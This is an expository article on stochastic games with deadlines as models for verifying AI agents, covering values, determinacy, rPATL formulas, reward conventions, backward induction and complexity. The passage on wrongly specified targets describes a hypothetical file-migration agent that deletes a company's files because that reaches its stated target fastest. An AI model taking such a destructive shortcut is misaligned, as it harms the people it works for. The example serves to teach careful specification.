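# Stochastic games with deadlines as a model of AI agents facing opponents: what verification guarantees and what it cannot certify about learned policies

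## What a stochastic game is

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of a process that moves from state to state in steps. Two players and chance together determine each step. One player, the controller, is the party whose success an analyst wants to guarantee, such as a robot, a network protocol, or a software agent with a job to finish. The other, the opponent, represents whatever may work against the controller and has no known probability. Chance covers failures and delays with known probabilities. Game theorists have studied the model since the 1950s. Computer scientists later adopted it for verification, which means checking by algorithm that a system meets a stated requirement.

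Chen, Forejt and colleagues give a typical requirement in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*. Two computers in a network must be able to act together so that a protocol finishes within 45 seconds with probability at least 0.95, whatever two other computers in the network do. This requirement combines a deadline, a probability and parties outside the designer's control. Kwiatkowska (2016) argues in *Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Games* that such requirements arise constantly in autonomous systems, since a self-driving car has to cope with other road users whose aims may conflict with its own.

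### A small game

An agent must complete a job. It begins in a state called "start", where it can try the quick way or the careful way. The quick way succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails permanently. The careful way leads to a state called "exposed", where the opponent chooses whether to obstruct or sabotage. If the opponent obstructs, the job succeeds with probability 0.5, and otherwise the game returns to "start". If the opponent sabotages, the job succeeds with probability 0.85 and otherwise fails permanently. Every move takes one step.

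| State | Who chooses | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | controller | quick | success 0.6, failure 0.4 |
| start | controller | careful | exposed 1 |
| exposed | opponent | obstruct | success 0.5, start 0.5 |
| exposed | opponent | sabotage | success 0.85, failure 0.15 |
| success | nobody | none | success 1 |
| failure | nobody | none | failure 1 |

The quick way decides the outcome in one step, while the careful way needs at least two. The opponent can either obstruct or sabotage the agent. Obstruction can use up time by sending the agent back, but it can never make the job fail outright. Sabotage can make the job fail permanently, but it also gives the agent a better chance of finishing immediately.

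### States, actions and runs

A state describes everything the model includes about the situation. An action is a move available in a state, and the transition probabilities give the chance of each next state once the action is known. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, a game has a finite set of states *S*, divided among the players according to who chooses in each state, a finite set of actions *A*, and a transition function Δ. For a state *s* and an available action *a*, Δ(*s*, *a*) is a probability distribution over *S*. In the small game, Δ(start, quick)(success) = 0.6. Every state must have at least one action, so "success" and "failure" each lead back to themselves. Once play reaches either one, it formally continues forever, but the state no longer changes.

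The next state depends only on the present state and the action. An agent that the opponent has sent back to "start" three times therefore faces the same odds as one that has just arrived. If the real system behaves differently, for example because each failed attempt wears down the equipment, the modeller has to include the wear in the state, with "start, fresh" and "start, worn" as separate states. This is always possible in principle, but it makes models large.

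A run is a complete course of play, a sequence of states and actions in which every transition has positive probability. (Chen and colleagues call it a path, and others call it a play.) A finite initial part of a run is called a history. Suppose the controller always takes the careful way and the opponent always obstructs. Then the four-step sequence start, exposed, start, exposed, success has probability 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25.

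Some authors, such as Kwiatkowska, represent the same game with separate states for chance, which alternate with the players' states. When the controller chooses "quick", play enters a chance state, and a random draw then selects success or failure. The two forms are equivalent, but one step in the table above becomes two transitions in Kwiatkowska's form, which affects any count of steps towards a deadline.

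Real systems often have more than two parties. Chen and colleagues reduce such games to two players by making everyone on the side that is supposed to achieve the goal player 1 and everyone else player 2. This treats each group as a single decision-maker, so it assumes that the second group coordinates perfectly, which is pessimistic unless its members really do.

### Strategies

A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's action after each history. Formally, it is a function that maps each history ending in one of the player's own states to a probability distribution over the actions available in that state.

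The first is memory. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state, as in "always take the quick way". A strategy with memory can also depend on what happened earlier, as in "take the careful way first, but if the opponent sends you back, take the quick way". Counting the steps already used is also a form of memory, and a player with a deadline has a reason to do it.

The second is randomisation. A deterministic strategy fixes one action after each history, while a randomised one may choose by tossing a coin. If the controller chooses between quick and careful with a fair coin, the next state after "start" is success with probability 0.3, failure with probability 0.2 and exposed with probability 0.5. The controller can change the coin's bias or stop using the coin, but it cannot change the 0.6 probability in the table that the quick way succeeds.

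In the small game, each player has only two memoryless deterministic strategies. If strategies can use memory, each player has infinitely many, because play can return to "start" any number of times.

Neyman notes in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* that the literature on one-player models often calls a strategy a "policy". In machine learning, the word usually means, more narrowly, a rule for acting that is learned in training and stored in a neural network. Such a policy can be read as a strategy because it also maps situations to actions, but it is not computed from the game.

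### Games with one player and with none

Removing one player's choices from a stochastic game gives a simpler model, and removing the other player's choices as well gives a still simpler one. *On Verification and Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems at Runtime* (Ujma, 2015) starts with the simplest model and builds up to the game.

A Markov chain has no players. Each state has one distribution over next states, and the probability of a finite run is the product of the transition probabilities along it. A Markov decision process (MDP) has one player, who picks an action in each state. That action determines the distribution over next states, so a run has a definite probability only once the player's strategy is fixed. A stochastic game adds a second player, whose choices the first does not control.

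The small game contains all of these. If the opponent commits to sabotage, only the controller still has choices to make, and the game becomes an MDP. If the controller also commits, for instance to the careful way, the game becomes a Markov chain. Neyman points out that the reduction to an MDP works when the fixed strategy is stationary, his term for memoryless. A fixed strategy with memory also gives an MDP, but a larger one whose states must include the strategy's memory.

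Fixing the controller's strategy instead gives an MDP in which the opponent is the only player. Solving this MDP gives the worst result the opponent can force on that strategy, whereas solving the full game gives the value, the best result the controller can guarantee against every opponent strategy.

### Why the opponent is not another kind of chance

To the controller, chance and the opponent look alike, because both produce events that it did not choose. The difference is in what the modeller knows. The 0.4 beside "quick" means that, over many attempts, about four in ten fail. The table gives no such frequency for the opponent's sabotage. It lists the opponent's two possible moves and allows any pattern of them, including patterns that depend on everything the controller has done so far.

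Computer scientists call such an open choice nondeterminism. The choice need not be malicious, or even made by something with a mind. Ujma mentions concurrency, where several programs run at once in an unpredictable order, as well as hostile environments and the actions that the system itself controls. Chen and colleagues suggest treating an unknown scheduler, the mechanism that decides which component runs when, as a player. Treating the scheduler as an opponent means asking for a guarantee that holds for every order of events.

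Suppose a modeller has no information about the opponent and assigns equal probability to obstruct and sabotage. The two rows for "exposed" then merge into one, with probability 0.675 of success, 0.25 of returning to start, and 0.075 of failure. Any probability computed from the merged row is correct for an opponent that chooses between the two actions with even odds, but may be wrong for any other.

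The error in the probability can be as large as 1. Chen and colleagues give a three-player example in which the third player decides, in one particular state, whether play may continue to the target. That player can always refuse, so the highest probability of reaching the target that the other two can guarantee is zero. If a fair coin replaces the third player, the other two can reach the target with probability one, because repeated tosses eventually produce the outcome that lets play continue.

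The opposite mistake is to give the opponent control over everything uncertain, including whether the quick way works. The opponent would then make it fail every time, including after sabotage. The controller's guaranteed chance of success would be zero, a safe but useless bound when the quick way in fact succeeds six times in ten. Before calculating anything, the modeller has to decide which events have known frequencies and can be left to chance, and which are unknown choices that belong to the opponent. A lost radio message, for example, is chance if interference causes it at a measured rate, but an opponent's move if someone may be jamming the channel.

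### From Shapley to reinforcement learning

In a turn-based game, such as the one above, only one player chooses an action in each state. In a game with simultaneous moves, both players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's action.

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953), using a model in which players move simultaneously. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game, meaning that the players' moves change the situation they face next. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, Shapley assumed a non-zero chance that play would stop at every step, so it was certain to end eventually. The small game does not satisfy this assumption, because the careful way always leads to "exposed". Gillette and Everett extended the theory to games of unlimited duration in 1957,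 as Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) recount in *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games*.

Anne Condon's *The complexity of stochastic games* (1992) introduced the simple stochastic game, the standard turn-based version in computer science. Two players move a token around a graph. One player chooses the next vertex when the token is at a "max" vertex, and the other chooses at a "min" vertex. At an "average" vertex, the token moves to a neighbour chosen uniformly at random. Play ends at one of two sinks, one for each winner. Condon asked whether the first player wins with probability above one half when both play their best, and proved that this question is in NP ∩ co-NP, which means that the correct answer, whether yes or no, always has a short proof that a computer can check quickly.

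The model entered machine learning by another route, through reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its behaviour through trial and reward. Reinforcement learning was based mathematically on the MDP. In 1994 Littman objected, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, that an MDP can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. He proposed "Markov games" instead, which turned out to be Shapley's stochastic games. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman regrets not having used the older name. He also observes that stochastic games (1953) came before MDPs (1957), so the MDP is better seen as a restricted game than the game as an extended MDP.

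Littman's 1994 experiment suggests how much the distinction between chance and an opponent matters in practice. Two players contest a ball on a four-by-five grid, choosing their moves simultaneously. Littman trained one policy with Q-learning, a method designed for MDPs, and another with minimax-Q, a variant that assumes the worst reply at every point. Both trained for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random, and they performed almost equally well against it, winning 99.4 and 99.3 per cent of completed games respectively. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policy won no games against its challenger, while the minimax-Q policy won 35 per cent. Perfect play would have won half, and Littman attributed the shortfall to insufficient training.

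Mistaking an opponent for chance explains only part of that collapse. Littman attributes much of it to Q-learning producing deterministic policies, because every deterministic attack in this simultaneous-move game has a perfect defence. Neither weakness showed up in the test against the random opponent.

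## What a guaranteed probability or expected reward means

Perfect play in Littman's ball game would have won half the games against any challenger. One half is therefore the game's value, which is the most a player can guarantee. The small game also has a value, which is easier to work out.

### The value of a game

Suppose the small game has no deadline. The probability that the agent eventually reaches "success" depends on both players' strategies. Each player has two memoryless deterministic strategies, so there are four pairings.

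| Controller always chooses | Opponent always obstructs | Opponent always sabotages | Worst case for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| careful | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The quick way never leads to "exposed", so the opponent cannot affect it. If the agent takes the careful way, obstruction only delays it, because it keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, so sabotage is the opponent's better reply. The value of the game at "start" is therefore 0.85, which the controller can guarantee by always taking the careful way.

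The general definition covers all strategies, including those that use memory or coin tosses. For a starting state *s* and a set of target states *T*, it is

val(*s*) = sup<sub>σ</sub> inf<sub>π</sub> Pr<sub>*s*</sub><sup>σ,π</sup>(reach *T*),

where σ ranges over the controller's strategies and π over the opponent's. The infimum (inf) is the probability that remains when the opponent replies to σ as damagingly as possible. The supremum (sup) is the best such figure over all choices of σ. Mathematicians write sup and inf instead of maximum and minimum because a best strategy may not exist. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, discuss a game with simultaneous moves in which one player can guarantee any probability below 1, but not 1 itself.

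The value is a lower limit, so the agent can do better. For example, if the opponent happens to obstruct every time, an agent that always takes the careful way will succeed with probability 1, well above the guaranteed 0.85. The guarantee concerns the chance of success over many runs, so a single failure does not contradict it.

### Determinacy

In the definition, the controller commits to a strategy and the opponent replies, knowing that strategy but not the results of future coin tosses. This order gives sup<sub>σ</sub> inf<sub>π</sub>, which Kiefer and colleagues call the lower value. If the opponent commits first, the result is inf<sub>π</sub> sup<sub>σ</sub>, the upper value. The lower value never exceeds the upper value, because a player does at least as well by replying to a known strategy as by committing first. A game is determined when the two values are equal.

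The table shows this for the small game. The controller's best reply gives 1 if the opponent commits to obstruction and 0.85 if the opponent commits to sabotage. The opponent prefers sabotage, so the upper value is 0.85 as well.

Determinacy is useful in practice when a game's value is below a requirement. Suppose a customer demands success with probability 0.9. In the small game, if the opponent always sabotages, no controller strategy succeeds with probability above 0.85. Searching for a better strategy is therefore pointless, and the designer has to change the system or the requirement.

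According to a chapter co-written by Sudderth, Donald Martin proved that a two-player game has a value if it has countably many states, finitely many actions, and a bounded payoff that depends on the play in any reasonable (technically, Borel-measurable) way. A payoff for reaching a target by a deadline meets that condition.

*A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) restates a stronger result for finite turn-based games in which the controller only has to reach a target eventually. Both players have optimal strategies that are memoryless and deterministic, so the four pairings in the table were enough. Memory or coin tosses would not let the controller guarantee more than 0.85 or help the opponent push the result lower.

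Determinacy can fail when a requirement combines several objectives, such as a minimum probability of success and a maximum average energy use. The controller may then be unable to guarantee that the requirement is met, even though no single opponent strategy prevents it, as Aistis Šimaitis shows in his 2013 doctoral thesis.

### Reading a requirement in rPATL

To check a requirement by computer, an analyst has to write it in a formal language. Chen and colleagues introduced one for stochastic games in 2012, called rPATL, which stands for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. A typical formula is

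⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ P<sub>≥0.8</sub> [ F<sup>≤3</sup> success ].

The formula means "the controller can ensure a probability of at least 0.8 of reaching success within three steps". The double angle brackets contain the players trying to meet the requirement. P<sub>≥0.8</sub> sets the probability, F means "at some point in the future", and the superscript is the deadline. "Ensure" means that the controller has a strategy for which the probability is at least 0.8 against every strategy of the opponent. An analyst can also replace the threshold with a question mark to ask for the value itself.

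This formula is true in the small game. The controller takes the careful way first, then the quick way if the opponent sends it back. This strategy succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 against obstruction and 0.85 against sabotage. Both memoryless deterministic strategies guarantee less within three steps. Always taking the quick way guarantees 0.6, and always taking the careful way guarantees 0.5 because a second careful attempt would finish too late. The result about memoryless strategies therefore does not hold with deadlines unless the state includes the number of steps left.

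The brackets may also contain several players, whom Chen and colleagues treat as one. This is optimistic because it assumes that these players coordinate perfectly, whereas the same assumption about the opponents is pessimistic. The optimism matters little in a turn-based game where everyone can see the state and the goal is simply to reach a target. An optimal strategy is then a table with one action for each state, so the players can agree on it beforehand and each can follow the rows for its own states.

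The optimism can be serious when players move simultaneously. In *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team*, Brice, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) describe two robots that have to push an object past a sliding door. At each step, an adversary opens the left or the right side while each robot pushes left or right. The robots win if both push towards the open side and try again if both push towards the closed side, but the object breaks if they push in different directions. Robots that share a hidden coin can always push the same way, so the object never breaks, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, and they eventually win with probability 1. If each robot tosses its own fair coin, an attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, breaks the object with probability 1/2 and otherwise starts again, so they eventually win with probability 1/3. Brice and colleagues report that no other way of randomising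 separately can guarantee more.

The order of commitment also matters. If the adversary had to commit first, the robots could win with probability at least 1/2. A merged-player calculation would give this team a value of 1, which is correct only if the robots have a private source of shared randomness.

### Expected rewards and runs that miss the target

Some requirements concern an amount, such as time, energy or money. The modeller assigns a number to each state, called a reward even when smaller is better, and adds up these numbers along a run until it reaches the target. The expected reward is the average of this total over all runs, weighted by their probabilities. The value is defined as before, with the expected reward replacing the probability. When a smaller total is better, the controller minimises the expected reward and the opponent maximises it.

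rPATL offers three rules for handling a run that never reaches the target, and they can give very different answers. Suppose each step in the small game adds one unit of time until the job succeeds or fails, and the controller takes the quick way.

| Convention | Total for a run that misses the target | Expected time of the quick way |
|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
| infinite | infinite | infinite |
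| cumulated | whatever the run has collected | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1 |

Under the infinite convention, the expected time to success in the small game is infinite for every controller strategy if the opponent replies well. The opponent can always keep the probability of success at or below 0.85, so at least 15 per cent of runs never succeed. Each of those runs counts as taking infinite time, which makes the average infinite. According to its manual, PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, uses this convention because a run that never reaches its goal usually goes on using time forever.

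The cumulated convention suits questions about resources, such as how much energy a device uses whether or not it finishes. It is misleading as a measure of speed, because the quick way gets the best possible score in the table, 1, even though it fails in two runs out of five. The zero convention is worse for this purpose, since each failure lowers the average time. It suits rewards that the controller wants to maximise and receives only on completion. Šimaitis gives the example of a company that pays £1 for each new customer someone refers, but only once that person has referred 100. A good strategy for such a reward may need memory, because a player who has already built up a large reward has more reason to play safe. For the other two conventions, Chen and colleagues prove that memoryless deterministic strategies are enough.

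In a worked example from the thesis, the choice of convention changes which strategy is best. Two agents want to complete a task, and a third agent can force them to start again with probability 1/2 after each attempt. A reliable way of starting costs 50 each time. A cheaper way costs 5, but one time in five it ends the attempt for good. Under the infinite convention, the agents must use the reliable way, at an expected cost of 50 / (1 − 0.5) = 100. Under the cumulated convention, the cheaper way is best, with an expected cost of 5 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 25/3, or about 8.3, but it completes the task in only two runs out of three.

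### Why an average is not a deadline guarantee

Even when every run reaches the target, the expected time is a poor guide to the probability of meeting a deadline. For example, a procedure that always takes 10 steps has the same expected time as one that takes 1 step with probability 0.9 and 91 steps with probability 0.1. With a deadline of 5 steps, the first procedure never succeeds and the second succeeds with probability 0.9. With a deadline of 10 steps, the first always succeeds, while the second still succeeds with probability 0.9.

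Optimising an average can also lead to the wrong strategy. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, describe an employee choosing how to travel to work. Minimising expected time selects the car, which takes 33 minutes on average but 71 in heavy traffic. The train arrives within 40 minutes 99 per cent of the time if the employee waits out a short delay. An employee who must arrive within 40 minutes with probability at least 0.95 should take the train, because driving misses that limit one time in ten.

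An average does give some information about deadlines, through Markov's inequality. If *T* is the number of steps taken, which cannot be negative, then for any positive number *d*

Pr(*T* ≥ *d*) ≤ E[*T*] / *d*.

The inequality holds because runs that take at least *d* steps contribute at least *d* times their probability to the average. In a game, if a strategy keeps the expected time at or below 10 against every opponent, the probability of taking at least *d* steps is at most 10/*d*, whichever opponent it faces.

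The bound from Markov's inequality is often weak because it must hold for every distribution with the same average. With an average of 10 steps, it guarantees success with probability 0.95 only for deadlines of 199 steps or more, although neither procedure above ever takes more than 91. For a deadline of 5 steps, it bounds the failure probability by 10/6, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. In the small game, the expected time is infinite, so the inequality gives no useful bound, even though the controller can ensure success within three steps with probability 0.8.

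The second moment of *T*, which is the average of *T*², gives a better bound for late deadlines. The chance of taking *d* steps or more is at most E[*T*²] / *d*². For the uneven procedure E[*T*²] is 829, so the bound at 200 steps falls from 0.05 to about 0.02. At 20 steps, however, the second-moment bound is above 1, and Markov's bound of 0.5 is better. Kura, Urabe and Hasuo (2018), in *Tail Probabilities for Randomized Program Runtimes via Martingales for Higher Moments*, automate this approach for computer programs that contain both random and adversarial choices. For one short program they prove that the chance of running for 400 steps or more is at most 0.0684. Such bounds are useful for programs whose variables can take infinitely many values. In a finite game they are unnecessary, since an algorithm can compute the probability of meeting the deadline directly.

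Safe reinforcement learning has the same problem. A common approach there limits the average cost, but *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) points out that this gives no guarantee about the worst outcomes. It instead uses conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen worst fraction of cases. For the worst tenth of runs, this average is 10 steps for the steady procedure and 91 for the uneven one. Chen and colleagues added another remedy to rPATL, because a bound on the average still allows individual runs with enormous costs. An analyst can set a deadline in units of a resource instead of steps, for example by requiring the controller to reach the target with probability above 0.9 while using at most 100 units.

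### The certificate and its premises

A certificate is a statement that a given strategy achieves at least a given value in a given game. The calculation above proves that taking the careful way and then the quick way achieves a value of at least 0.8 with a deadline of three steps. This is a fact about the game, and any claim about a real agent based on it is conditional on further premises.

If

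1. the states and moves in the game cover the real system,
2. the transition probabilities are right,
3. the opponent has only the moves and information that the game gives it,
4. the deployed agent plays the computed strategy, and
5. the target states express what is wanted,

then the agent will do its job within three steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever the opponent does.

Solving the game more accurately cannot establish any of these premises, because they concern how the game relates to something outside it. A false premise does not always make the conclusion false. If the quick way works seven times in ten instead of the modelled six, the agent does better than the certified value. But the certificate is no longer a reason to believe the conclusion, and someone has to find out whether the error helps or hurts the agent. Later sections examine inaccurate probabilities, learned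 policies that differ from the computed strategy, and opponents with moves that the modeller left out. The target comes first because it determines what the solver searches for.

### Wrongly specified targets

Suppose an agent has to move a company's files from an old server to a new one, and the modeller defines the target as every state in which the old server is empty. Deleting the files without copying them reaches the target in one step and never fails, whereas copying them first takes several steps and sometimes fails. The optimal strategy is therefore to delete everything without copying it, and the solver correctly computes a value of 1. The company loses its files even if the probabilities are exact, the opponent is fully modelled and the agent follows the strategy faithfully.

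Such mistakes do more harm in a target for optimisation than in an ordinary job description. A human technician given the same careless instruction would probably copy the files anyway. A solver compares all strategies only by the stated target, so if a shortcut reaches that target more reliably than the intended work does, the optimal strategy will use the shortcut. Tight deadlines increase the risk because shortcuts are usually faster. A high value can therefore be a reason to inspect the strategy, especially if the job seemed difficult.

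People also need to inspect the formula, and researchers can test how well they do it. *STL* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants, some of them recruited from formal-methods research groups, read specifications for robot movements and decided whether plans that met a specification would always win a game of capture the flag. Each question had a correct answer because the rules of the game define winning exactly. The company in the example has no such rules to compare with its formula, so someone has to work out what else it wants besides an empty server.

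One obvious correction is to require that the new server hold all the files when the old one is empty. This still leaves open what happens on the way. The agent might make room on the new server by erasing another department's data, and a formula that mentions only the final state would count the run as a success. rPATL has an operator for this, called "until". The formula

⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ P<sub>≥0.95</sub> [ intact U<sup>≤*k*</sup> moved ]

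means that the agent can ensure, with probability at least 0.95, that it completes the move within *k* steps and that all data remain intact until then. A run that destroys data before the move is complete counts as a failure, even if the files arrive on time. The modeller can write this condition only if the states of the game record whether the other department's data still exist. If they do not, two situations that differ greatly to the company are the same state in the game, and no formula can tell them apart.

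## Deadlines and how they are solved backwards

In the small game, an agent with three steps should take the careful way first, then the quick way if the opponent sends it back. An algorithm can find such strategies by backward induction, which starts at the deadline and works back. With no steps left, the outcome is settled. With one step left, each player only has to compare the settled outcomes that its actions can lead to. The algorithm then uses those results to compare actions with two steps left, and so on.

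### The recursion

Let *v*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) be the highest probability of reaching the target set *T* within *k* steps that the controller can guarantee from state *s*. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) defines the one-player version under the name "optimal step-bounded reachability probability". States in *T* have value 1 for every *k*. All other states have value 0 when *k* = 0. For *k* ≥ 1 and a state *s* outside *T*,

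*v*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> Δ(*s*, *a*)(*s*′) · *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*s*′) if the controller chooses in *s*,

*v*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) = min<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> Δ(*s*, *a*)(*s*′) · *v*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*s*′) if the opponent chooses in *s*.

The sum averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Kwiatkowska's form of the game has separate chance states, so the average becomes a third case alongside the maximum and the minimum, and a deadline of *k* steps becomes 2*k*. The only change needed for an "until" requirement, such as keeping all data intact until the move is complete, is that states that break the condition get value 0 for every *k*.

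Rewards collected over *k* steps follow the same pattern. If *r*(*s*) is the reward in state *s*, then *w*<sub>0</sub>(*s*) = 0 and

*w*<sub>*k*</sub>(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + opt<sub>*a*</sub> Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> Δ(*s*, *a*)(*s*′) · *w*<sub>*k*−1</sub>(*s*′),

where opt is a maximum if the player choosing in *s* wants a large total and a minimum otherwise. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018), in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration*, trace the one-player version to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s.

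Suppose each step spent in "start" or "exposed" takes one unit of time, the agent always takes the careful way, and the opponent wants to keep it busy for as long as possible. The opponent's best strategy is to obstruct every time. From "exposed" with three steps left, the expected busy time is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so from "start" with four steps left it is 1 + 2 = 3. An opponent that wants to prevent success behaves differently, as the next calculation shows.

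### The small game solved

In the table below, each row uses the values from the row above it.

| Steps left | quick | careful | Value of start | obstruct | sabotage | Value of exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
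| 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The quick way gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 whenever at least one step is left. The careful way always leads to "exposed", so its value is that of "exposed" with one step fewer left. Obstruction leads to success or back to "start" with one step fewer left, each with probability 0.5. Sabotage gives 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85. The controller picks the larger of its two values, and the opponent picks the smaller of its two.

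The controller therefore plays "quick" with at most two steps left and "careful" with three or more. With two steps left, playing "careful" allows only one attempt, and the opponent can limit its chance of success to 0.5. A third step leaves time for a quick attempt after the careful one.

The opponent obstructs with at most three steps left and sabotages with four or more. Obstruction works by using up time, so it is a poor choice when the agent has plenty of steps left. With four steps left in "exposed", an agent that the opponent sends back still has three steps and a 0.8 chance of success. Obstruction would leave the agent with a total chance of 0.9, which is higher than its chance under sabotage.

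From five steps on, the value of "start" stays at 0.85, which is also its value without a deadline. In many games the value approaches the no-deadline value but never reaches it, so games without deadlines need other methods. The table also gives the shortest deadline for a required probability, which is three steps for 0.8 and five for 0.85.

### Counting the steps left

Always taking the careful way is optimal without a deadline, but with a deadline of five steps it guarantees only 0.75, although the game's value is 0.85. The opponent can obstruct twice, which leaves the agent at "start" with one step left, too few for a third careful attempt. An optimal agent would take the quick way at that point. Against such an agent, obstructing no longer helps the opponent, whose best reply is to sabotage at once.

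An optimal strategy is thus a table with an action for each combination of state and number of steps left. In an MDP, according to Balaji and colleagues, a strategy is optimal exactly when it always picks an action that attains the maximum in the recursion for the steps that remain. Such a strategy needs no other memory and no randomness, and the same is true in turn-based games. But the agent has to count the remaining steps correctly. If it counts three when two are left, it will take the careful way and guarantee 0.5 instead of 0.6.

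The recursion needs only the state and the number of steps left, because the next state never depends on earlier events. After one step, what remains is the same game with a deadline one step shorter. This also lets us prove the recursion correct by induction. The values for zero steps are right by definition. If the values for *k* − 1 steps are right, then the best action with *k* steps left is the one with the best average of those values, so the values for *k* steps are right too.

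The calculation ends after *k* rounds, so it does not need to approximate a limit. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes its results as exact for properties with a deadline and approximate for those without.

"Exact" here means exact apart from rounding error. Software that works with fractions gets the true value, while software that works with rounded decimals makes a small error in each round. Taking maxima, minima and averages never enlarges an existing error, so at worst the errors add up. If each round adds at most 10<sup>−15</sup>, a million rounds add at most 10<sup>−9</sup>. But if the model itself is wrong, for example because the quick way does not really succeed six times in ten, the computed value can be wrong by an amount that depends on the deadline.

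### The cost of a long deadline

Each round uses every transition in the game once, so the total work is proportional to *k* times the number of transitions. The small game has seven transitions out of "start" and "exposed", so a deadline of a million steps requires seven million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a moment. Real models are larger and may need short steps. With steps of one microsecond, a 45-second deadline requires 45 million rounds, or 45 trillion multiplications in a model with a million transitions.

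Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the input. Backward induction takes exponential time when *k* is written in binary, because each extra digit doubles the number of rounds. One million, for example, has only 20 binary digits.

For three decades, it was an open question whether a much faster method exists. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the problem is P-complete when the deadline is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP, so an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, but running many processors in parallel probably wouldn't make it much faster. For deadlines written in binary, they knew only that exponential time is enough.

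Balaji and colleagues proved that it is EXPTIME-complete to decide, given an MDP, a starting state, a deadline written in binary and an action, whether some optimal strategy begins with that action. This holds both for expected reward and for the probability of reaching a target in time. Every problem solvable in exponential time translates efficiently into this one, and some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. Every MDP is also a game, so the problem is at least as hard for games, where backward induction still solves it in exponential time.

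The proof uses the recursion to simulate a computer. Balaji and colleagues start from a machine that runs for exponentially many steps and turn it into a short program that repeatedly adds numbers and takes maxima. They then build an MDP with a state for each of the program's variables. A choice of action represents a maximum, and a fair coin toss between two states represents a sum. After *i* rounds, the value of each state is the number in its variable divided by 2<sup>*i*</sup>. Finding the best first action then amounts to determining what the machine does.

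This construction depends on comparing two values exactly, however close they are, and writing out such values can take exponentially many digits. An analyst usually asks instead whether any strategy meets the deadline with at least a given probability, such as 0.95. Balaji and colleagues left the exact complexity of that question open. For a threshold of 1, they note that it can be answered in polynomial time in an MDP. Since no run may then be late, chance can be treated as an opponent, and the set of states from which success is certain stops growing after at most as many rounds as there are states.

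### Budgets of cost

A deadline can also be a limit on energy or money. In *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, Haase and Kiefer (2014) study MDPs in which each transition has a whole-number cost and the agent must reach its target without overspending. Their method adds the cost so far to the state. All amounts above the budget mean failure, so the algorithm can treat them as one, which keeps the enlarged model finite.

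The same idea works in a game. If *v*(*s*, *b*) is the value of state *s* with budget *b* left, a transition to *s*′ at cost *c* is worth *v*(*s*′, *b* − *c*), or 0 if *c* exceeds *b*. When every move costs at least one unit, the algorithm can fill in the values in increasing order of *b*, just as it did for steps. Zero-cost moves make this harder, because play can then cycle without using any budget. Each budget level becomes a game without a deadline, which the algorithm has to solve before moving on to the next.

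Haase and Kiefer use a small example to show why the agent has to keep track of what it has spent. The budget is 5, and an opening move costs 1 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a safe action that always costs 3 and a risky one that costs 1 or 6 with equal probability. If it has spent 1, it should choose the safe action, which brings the total to 4. If it has spent 3, the safe action would exceed the budget, so it should choose the risky one. This strategy stays within budget with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Always choosing the same action gives only 0.5, even if it is the safe one, which has the lower average cost.

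The switch can come very late. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) contains an example in which the best strategy keeps trying one action until the total is one unit below the bound, then falls back on another.

Budgets written in binary cause the same exponential growth as deadlines written in binary. Haase and Kiefer prove that the threshold question is EXPTIME-complete when the requirement combines several bounds on the total cost, for example "at most 100, but not between 40 and 50". Their result is for MDPs in which every strategy eventually reaches the target. They left open whether a single upper bound is as hard. Separate budgets for different resources also make the model much larger in practice, because the numbers of levels multiply. Limits of 100 units each on energy and money require about 10,000 copies of every state.

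### Clocks

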